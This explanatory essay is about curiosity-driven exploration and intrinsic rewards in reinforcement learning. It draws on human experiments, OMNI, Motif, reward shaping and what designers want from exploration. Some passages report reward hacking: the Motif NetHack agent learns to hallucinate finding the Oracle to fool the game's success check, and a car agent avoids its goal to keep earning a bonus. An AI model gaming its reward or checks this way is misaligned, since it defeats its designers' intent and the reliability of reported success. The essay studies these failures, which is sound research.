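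Modirshanechi and colleagues recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57. They arranged for everyone's first choice in the fourth state to lead into the random region, so a single visit isn't evidence of curiosity. But people went back, spending about 14 percentage points more of their time there in the second half of the first episode than in the first half, and about 14 points less in the traps.

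From the second episode on, the 21 people who had found the 2-franc goal searched longest and spent the most time among the random pictures. Their searches did not get shorter over episodes 2 to 5. The data are 3.7 times as likely if there was no trend as if there was one, which is moderate evidence from a small group. Some of the 17 people who had found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring the random pictures, although they knew there was no better goal.

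The study may understate this last effect. The researchers excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times as many actions as their group's average in the later episodes. Three of the four had found the 4-franc goal. If they spent those extra actions among the random pictures, the analysis left out the people most attracted to the noise.

Most participants had learned how to get back to the goal. When they drew a map at the end, at least 75% of them drew any given link on the route from the traps to the last state before the goals, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route. Not knowing the route therefore doesn't explain why they kept wandering off it.

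But they could know the way to one goal without knowing that the random region contained no others. Someone who moved from one random picture to the next would still have about 17 of the 50 left to see after 50 moves, and would need about 220 moves on average to see them all. Even then they couldn't be sure there was no other goal, because they didn't know that there were only 50 pictures. The search was worth some effort for the 2-franc group, because finding the 4-franc goal in each of the four remaining episodes would have earned them 16 francs instead of 8.

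### A kind of novelty that doesn't fade

The researchers fitted four models to participants' choices to find out what drew them to the region. All four models included a reward for money, and three each added an intrinsic reward, for novelty, surprise or information gain. The fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its initial reward estimates for untried actions were high. The researchers fitted the models to two thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest. The novelty model performed clearly best, followed by the information-gain model.

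Novelty here means

r = −ln(share of past visits spent in this state)

Suppose an agent spends half its time among the 50 random pictures and half among the eight ordinary states, with each half split evenly. Each random picture then accounts for 1% of visits and gives the agent a reward of 4.6, while each ordinary state accounts for 6.25% and gives 2.8. These rewards are the same after a million steps as after a thousand, because they depend on each state's share of visits and not on the number of visits. RND's reward would fade as its predictor learned the 50 pictures.

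Information gain does fade here, as the agent learns how the states are connected. In a 2023 conference poster, *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues compared the 2-franc group with simulations they had made before collecting the data. The group's steady search matched the simulated agents that sought only novelty, not those that sought only information gain or surprise.

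The evidence still doesn't establish that people compute novelty. The winning model has 27 adjustable parameters, and the researchers describe such models as ways to summarise data rather than theories of how people think. It predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first episode and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. The other models also approximately reproduced some of the main patterns, and none of them represents a person who reasons that a better goal might be among the pictures they haven't seen. The model without intrinsic reward comes closest, but it represents optimism about untried actions rather than a belief about where the missing goals are.

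The researchers didn't test learning progress as a separate model. They group it with information gain because both rewards vanish with experience, and they expect their conclusion to hold for the whole group. Ten and colleagues left novelty out of their main model, but when they added a measure of familiarity as a check, success rate and progress remained important.

### How both results can hold

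The two experiments gave people different tasks. In the monster game, participants chose which of four activities to practise. They had already tried all four, and no choice could reveal a hidden prize. In the picture game, they chose where to look for a reward, which might be in a place they hadn't seen yet. The same person could follow learning progress when choosing what to practise and novelty when searching for a reward.

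The hope of a better reward explains much of the difference, since people spent less time in the random region when the goal they had already found was worth more. But it can't explain why some people kept exploring after finding the best goal. One possible reason is the kind of noise. The random monsters offered only right or wrong guesses, whereas the random region offered 50 different pictures, and people may find the first kind dull but still be drawn to the second. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare exploring the region to switching TV channels or scrolling through videos on social media, rather than to watching static.

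In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), Poli, Meyer and colleagues had 55 people guess where three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. Participants got no reward for correct guesses and could switch characters whenever they liked. They were more likely to leave a character when their learning progress was low, and when switching they favoured characters they had seen less and those that promised more progress. Novelty had the stronger effect at first, but its influence declined over time. When asked afterwards, participants tended to say that their least favourite character was the one with the noisiest hiding places.

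This fits the idea that people combine novelty and progress, but a lucky guess again counts as progress, because Poli and colleagues calculated progress as the fall in prediction error from one trial to the next. People may simply have stayed after a good guess and left after a bad one. Poli and colleagues also cite a 2014 experiment by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb with 64 games of varying difficulty, in which the progress people reported did not predict which game they chose next.

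### What this means for artificial agents

These experiments don't support the claim that people naturally avoid noise. They suggest that learning progress has some influence on what people practise, but also that people keep visiting random places, at least when they hope to find something there. An agent that faithfully copied human exploration might well be attracted to noise too. A designer who keeps the sensitivity to progress but removes this attraction needs a reason other than the human example.

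Using people to justify learning progress is also partly circular. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers first proposed learning progress as a practical way for artificial agents to learn, and only later as a hypothesis about the human brain. Oudeyer worked on both the robot that learned to predict a toy's movements and the monster experiment. The human studies therefore test an idea that came from work on machines, and even a clear success would show only that people do something similar, not that it is a good way to explore.

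A better argument for learning progress is that it helps the learner. People guided by progress had a higher mastery rate, which is some evidence for this, and experiments with artificial agents can test it directly by changing only the reward.

The human results don't justify building agents that seek novelty. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that people seek novelty because it is easy to compute, although it is not the best strategy. Counting visits is easy when there are 61 distinct pictures. An agent that never receives exactly the same image twice can't count visits so simply, so novelty may be hard for it to compute.

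The results also do not show that an agent should always avoid noise. The researchers had put no goal in the random region, but participants could find that out only by looking. If one of the 50 pictures had been the 4-franc goal, an agent that left as soon as it recognised the region as random would probably have missed it.

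## What do the repairs show about what designers want from exploration?

Whether an agent should leave a region it has recognised as random depends on what the exploration is for. Papers on intrinsic rewards seldom state this, but readers can partly infer it from how researchers grade their agents and which behaviours they call failures and change the reward to prevent. Both suggest that many designers want exploration to be useful or interesting as well as informative, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

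### Grades that differ from the reward

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained curious agents without game scores and then graded them by those scores. They also hid the end of each game from the agents. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of +1 for every step survived is enough to train an agent to a high score, so showing the agent when a game ends would reveal part of the task.

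The curious agents still did well at Breakout. The more bricks they hit in a row, the more complicated the remaining pattern became, and dying brought back the full wall they had seen many times before. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at laying out a path that keeps leading to something new. If so, a high score reflects the design of the game as well as the quality of the exploration.

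"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" calls the score "just a proxy" for exploration, because a game's points could be arbitrary. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent can do worse than a random one. The paper suggests that the score may have had little to do with what the agent explored, or that the agent may have explored inefficiently. Deciding between these explanations requires an idea of good exploration that doesn't depend on the score.

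When Pathak and colleagues tested ensemble disagreement on a real robot arm, they measured how often it touched an object, which was even further from the reward. The arm had three objects on a table in front of it and could push or grasp at any point. Its reward was the disagreement among its five models about what the camera would show next, and touching objects played no part in it. After 700 training interactions, the researchers put unfamiliar objects on the table and let each trained policy take 80 actions. About 67% of the disagreement policy's actions touched an object, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error.

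The gap between 67% and 1% reflects both the reward and the training method. The prediction-error policy learned through REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that needs many samples. Disagreement doesn't depend on the actual outcome, so the researchers could calculate directly how to change an action to increase it. In a simulation that used disagreement as the reward for both methods, the direct one learned about ten times faster.

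The choice of grade also shows what the designers want. According to Pathak and colleagues, it captures how quickly the policy learns to explore "an interesting part of space". But an arm that nudged the same cup 54 times would score as well as one that explored all three objects. If the five models' predictions about pushes converged, the reward for pushing would fade. The arm might then go back to prodding the bare table, which would lower its grade even though it was still maximising its reward.

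One shouldn't read too much into this. Researchers may count touches and points simply because they are easy to count.

### Reasoning backwards from a repair

One could infer from each repair that the designer wanted something unstated that the old reward left out. When an agent collects a lot of reward by watching static, the designer objects and replaces the reward.

Defenders of intrinsic rewards can answer that the designers stated their aim openly. Burda and colleagues introduce their reward as a measure of how informative a transition was, and Schmidhuber was already trying to improve the agent's model in 1991. Static is uninformative and doesn't improve the model, so an agent that keeps watching it fails by the designers' own standard. On this view, information gain is a better measure of what prediction error was meant to measure. This reply seems right for the noisy TV.

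Three other cases are harder because the agent does achieve what its reward is for. An agent that hides encryption keys from itself shortens its record of the past, one that measures irrelevant coins learns about the world, and one that dances with skulls sees rare screens. Calling any of this behaviour a failure requires a standard that isn't in the reward.

Practising designers object to learning that is real but pointless, though a defender could accept it on the grounds that a coin's bias is a fact like any other. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) worry about an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is learnable, so a learning-progress reward would not discourage this.

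Designers can use objections like this to rule out targets more easily than to find the right one, and they may not know what they want until they see an agent do something else. Plausible targets include an accurate model of everything, competence at later tasks, and whatever people find interesting.

### An accurate model of everything

The best reason to want a complete model is that nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. Viteri and colleagues make this idea precise by comparing policies according to whether one agent's record can imitate another's. Suppose record A can imitate record B to within 1%, whichever possible world is the real one. Someone who later chooses among options with payoffs between 0 and 1 then loses at most 0.01 in expected payoff by relying on A instead of B. An agent whose record can imitate every other record to any accuracy is therefore prepared for all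 such choices, without the designer having to list them.

Some rewards match this target. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent rules none of them out at the start, its total undiscounted information gain rises whenever its exploration strictly improves in this sense. Rewards based on other measures of belief change can fail to match the target.

Suppose there are four unknown yes-or-no facts, which makes 16 equally likely possible worlds, and the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities. Learning all four facts at once gives a reward of 1.875. Learning them one by one gives 1 per fact, so an agent that had to choose would learn two facts separately, for a reward of 2, rather than all four together. Under information gain, two facts give 1.39 nats and four give 2.77, whether the agent learns them together or separately.

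This target also gives a designer grounds to object in some of the hard cases, even if the designer doesn't care whether knowledge is useful. If an encryption device draws its keys at random by a rule the agent already knows, the agent could generate similar streams by rolling dice, so running the device adds nothing to what the agent can imitate from its record. Dancing with a skull also adds nothing once the agent can predict how the skull moves.

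But a complete model includes permanent facts that nobody cares about, such as the bias of every pixel on a TV. The criterion of Viteri and colleagues does not favor trying the switch before measuring those biases, because it sets no common deadline for learning different things.

A real agent has limited time and a limited network, so it can't learn everything. Kim and colleagues' ideal version of learning progress makes the choice of what is worth knowing explicit, because it measures the model's error on a fixed set of test cases that someone has to pick.

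### Competence at later tasks

Perhaps designers want knowledge only because it will help the agent do something later. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formalizes this idea by defining an optimal reward. Given an agent, a range of environments it might face, and a fitness function that scores its whole life, the optimal reward is the one that leads that agent to the highest average fitness across those environments.

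One of their experiments placed an agent in a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes. The agent's fitness rose by 1 each time it ate, and it could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half-open, so opening boxes was worthwhile even while they were empty. When the food appeared, the agent had already learned how to get it, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

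This is a strong case for intrinsic reward, because an automated search found it useful without anyone assuming that curiosity is good. It also gives reason to doubt that a reward shows what its designer wants. Someone who saw only the winning reward might conclude that its designer wanted open boxes, when only eating counted.

The size of such a reward also matters. In a second experiment, the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, although drinking added nothing to its fitness. The best rewards included a thirst penalty of about 0.04 per step. With some other rewards, the agent avoided thirst far more successfully but didn't eat often enough.

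Singh and colleagues judge a reward by everything the agent does while learning, so a reward can be optimal in their sense even if maximising it would lead to absurd behaviour. By that measure, RND might be an excellent choice for an agent that finds every room before it starts "dancing with skulls". This challenges the standard of judging a reward by whether an agent that maximises it escapes the trap, at least for agents that will never get near that maximum.

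*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes how an agent that could plan perfectly would explore to earn more reward later. The paper treats everything the agent has observed so far as part of its current state, so the agent can plan its own learning. The value of information is then the extra task reward an ideal agent could expect from using its observations rather than only its initial beliefs.

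Suppose the agent will later bet on one flip of a coin and win 1 if it guesses correctly. If it thinks every bias is equally likely and has not yet flipped the coin, it expects to win 0.50. After one practice flip it expects to win 0.67, and if it knew the bias exactly it would expect to win 0.75. The first practice flip is therefore worth 0.17, and all later practice flips together are worth at most 0.08. If there is no bet and nothing else depends on the coin, the practice flips are worth nothing. Information gain gives the same reward for a practice flip whether or not there is a bet.

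An agent that explores only for task reward may also leave useful things undiscovered. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a caterpillar that hatches on a weed it can safely eat. There is a one-in-ten chance that a neighbouring bush is a better source of food, but getting there uses energy. The caterpillar should go and look if it gives enough weight to future meals, but if it cares mostly about the next meal, it should stay put, and it will never find out whether the bush is better. A designer who objects to that outcome wants the agent either to care more about future rewards or to value knowledge for its own sake.

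The main difficulty is that competence depends on the task, so the designer needs a list of likely tasks, or at least some idea of how probable each one is. People often turn to intrinsic rewards because they have neither. Even Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on tasks from a standard set, so someone had already decided that running and flipping were worth learning.

### What people find interesting

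Zhang and colleagues think that no simple formula will capture what is worth learning. They compare the problem to the judge Potter Stewart's remark "I know it when I see it". They propose asking a language model, since people have written a great deal about what they find interesting or boring.

They tested the method, called OMNI, in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. At each stage the agent received a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and earned a reward of 1 for completing it. There were 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that repeated them with different numbers, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. OMNI selected tasks more often when the agent's success rate on them was changing, but divided a task's chance of selection by 1,000 if the language model GPT-3 classified it as boring.

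| How the next task was chosen | Interesting tasks learned | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement (OMNI) | 14 | 82 |

These are medians over ten runs, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. OMNI's agent learned more tasks overall, so it must have learned many boring ones while learning the interesting ones.

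This is good evidence that learning progress alone can waste an agent's time. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 can predict what people find interesting, because the researchers chose the interesting tasks themselves, taking the 15 of the game's 22 original tasks that had nothing to do with survival. They also prompted GPT-3 for "interestingly different" skills and gave it examples, so it largely had to identify near-repetitions. It did that almost as well as an oracle given the right answers.

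In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 also invented the tasks. The agent learned 13 of them, compared with 2 when a learning-progress method chose from randomly generated tasks. Much of this advantage may have come from GPT-4 suggesting easier tasks. It could suggest picking up a knife, whereas a random task might require breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread.

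In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate how interesting and how difficult they found competition mathematics problems. The models' average ratings explained 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. One half of the people explained 72% of the variation in the other half's, so on average ratings, some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

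The models did worse at reproducing how much people's ratings differ. For all but one model, the spread of ratings was clearly further from the human spread than the spreads of two halves of the human group were from each other. The models' ratings of interest also tended to follow difficulty too closely. Difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in interest for a typical person, but at least 90% for the reasoning models. An agent that relied on such a model to choose its tasks might get hard problems where people would have preferred elegant ones.

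Human interest is an ambiguous target, since random pictures attracted some of the people in Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment. But a language model learns mostly from what people write, and it may be an advantage for designers that this writing probably reflects what people think is worth their attention more than what actually holds it.

### Would a machine learn from what interests people?

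Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI has worked in practice but doubt that it will generalise. They argue that what a person would want to learn next may not be what would produce progress for a machine with a different architecture and different knowledge. A language model has no special insight into what it could learn itself, and it may be unable to tell promising directions from dead ends in areas that people haven't explored.

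This objection is weaker against the Crafter version of OMNI, which measures progress by the agent's own success rate. GPT-3 can't make an unlearnable task look promising, but it can keep the agent away from a useful task that sounds dull. The objection is stronger in the kitchen, because the agent can't make progress on a task that GPT-4 never generates. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a later version, adds a check in which a model compares each new task with similar earlier ones and labels it as interesting or not. This helps filter out repetitive tasks but doesn't recover those the generator missed.

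The objection also rests on an assumption about the designer's goal. Human taste is at best a rough guide if the designer wants the machine to learn as much as it can. But if the designer wants it to learn things that people value, human taste is part of the goal, and rapid progress on something nobody cares about doesn't serve that goal.

The language model may also be one more proxy for an agent to exploit. Zhang and colleagues warn that if someone trained a task generator to produce whatever the model labels as interesting, those labels might stop being a good sign that a task is interesting. They suggest updating the model with fresh human judgements, which would correct some mistakes after they appear.

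In their own experiments, the agent had little reason to exploit the model by making a dull activity look exciting, because it earned reward for completing a task, not for GPT-3's approval of the task. The risk grows when the model's judgement becomes the reward, as in *Motif* (2023), which trains an agent to play the dungeon game NetHack. With only the language model's reward, the agent played rather like a person, killing more monsters and staying alive longer.

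When the researchers combined this reward with the game's own reward for finding a character called the Oracle, the agent learned to hallucinate having found it. The agent didn't fool a language model; it exploited the game's check for success, which accepted the hallucination. The case shows that adding a sensible judge doesn't close loopholes elsewhere in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a collection of 26 surprising behaviours by AI systems.

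### Does the optimum matter if the bonus is harmless?

Some researchers would say that designers don't need to search for the right target, because an intrinsic reward is only a bonus that helps the agent find the task reward. It doesn't matter what would maximise the bonus, as long as the bonus goes away or can't change which policy is best.

The simplest way to do this is to reduce β, the weight of the intrinsic reward, over time. Caron and colleagues note that a persistent bonus may bias the agent away from the best policy. But a smaller β weakens useful and useless exploration equally, so an agent that has watched TV until the bonus fades starts on the task having learned nothing about the switch.

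A cleverer method is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γ · φ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the place in front of the TV has a potential of 10, every other place has 0, and there is no discounting. The agent earns 10 when it arrives, nothing while it stays, and −10 when it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying costs it 0.1 per step. The bonus can draw the agent to the TV but can't make it worthwhile to sit there.

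Most intrinsic rewards don't have this form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists visit counts, prediction error and RND among those that can change the best policy. Lidayan and colleagues show how to convert many of them to it by making the potential depend on everything the agent has observed so far. They prove that if this potential never falls and has an upper limit, the bonus eventually stops noticeably affecting which policy is best.

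In one of their tests, an agent could pull any of 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers it had tried. With their discount factor of 0.9, the bonus for a new lever was 0.9 higher than for one already tried. Once the agent had tried them all, every lever earned the same bonus. The agent tried more levers than it would have without the bonus and still settled on the rewarding lever. When the bonus was instead for variety in its last ten pulls, the agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

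They also propose a version of curiosity that would resist the noisy TV. Part of its potential is the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. Watching static can't raise that accuracy forever. But someone has to choose the transitions and so decide what is worth knowing, as with Kim and colleagues' test cases.

The potential needs an upper limit. Without one, a designer could define the potential as the agent's total surprise so far, and with no discounting every look at the TV would still earn the full reward for surprise. Lidayan and colleagues include the limit in their theorem for ordinary training but not in a related theorem about systems that learn how to learn, which also needs a limit of this kind. Information gain fits their scheme naturally, as they say, if the set of facts to learn is fixed, but not if a machine keeps dispensing new coins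 whose biases count as facts about the world.

Even where the guarantee holds, the agent may learn nothing useful from the bonus. Lidayan and colleagues trained an agent to drive a car out of a valley, with a bonus for being far from the bottom. The agent learned to avoid the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Turning the car's current distance into a potential removed that incentive but didn't help the agent learn. The agent learned faster when the potential was the greatest distance the car had reached so far, smoothed over time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that earlier methods with such guarantees are effectively unsuitable for hard exploration problems with long episodes, and introduces a method that works better in Montezuma's Revenge.

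So the reply holds when there is a task. The designer has already stated a target, and the intrinsic reward only has to help the agent reach it. If that reward has a bad optimum, learning takes longer, but the final behaviour needn't change. When there is no task, as with Plan2Explore during exploration, every policy earns the same task reward of zero. A guarantee that the best policy stays the best then rules out no policy, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the intrinsic reward.

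### What each repair presumes

For each repair, the last column of the table shows what the designer of an agent without a task would have to want for the agent's highest-reward behaviour to count as a success. None of these goals includes a later task or anybody's interest.

| Repair | What it rewards | What would earn the most | What the designer would have to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | A fall in the model's error | An endless supply of things that are quick to learn, perhaps including things the agent has forgotten | Better and better forecasts, whatever they are about |
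| Compression progress | Bits saved on the record of the past | Data that look random until the agent gets the key | A shorter account of the past, even if the agent created the puzzle itself |
| Information gain | Changes in beliefs about the world | Many unknown facts that are quick to learn, relevant or not | An accurate model of everything, with every nat worth the same |
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar observations | Images that never repeat and don't resemble earlier ones | To have seen as many different things as possible |
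| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between the models' predictions | Situations where more experience barely reduces the disagreement, such as chaotic movement | Experience wherever the models differ, even if they hardly improve |
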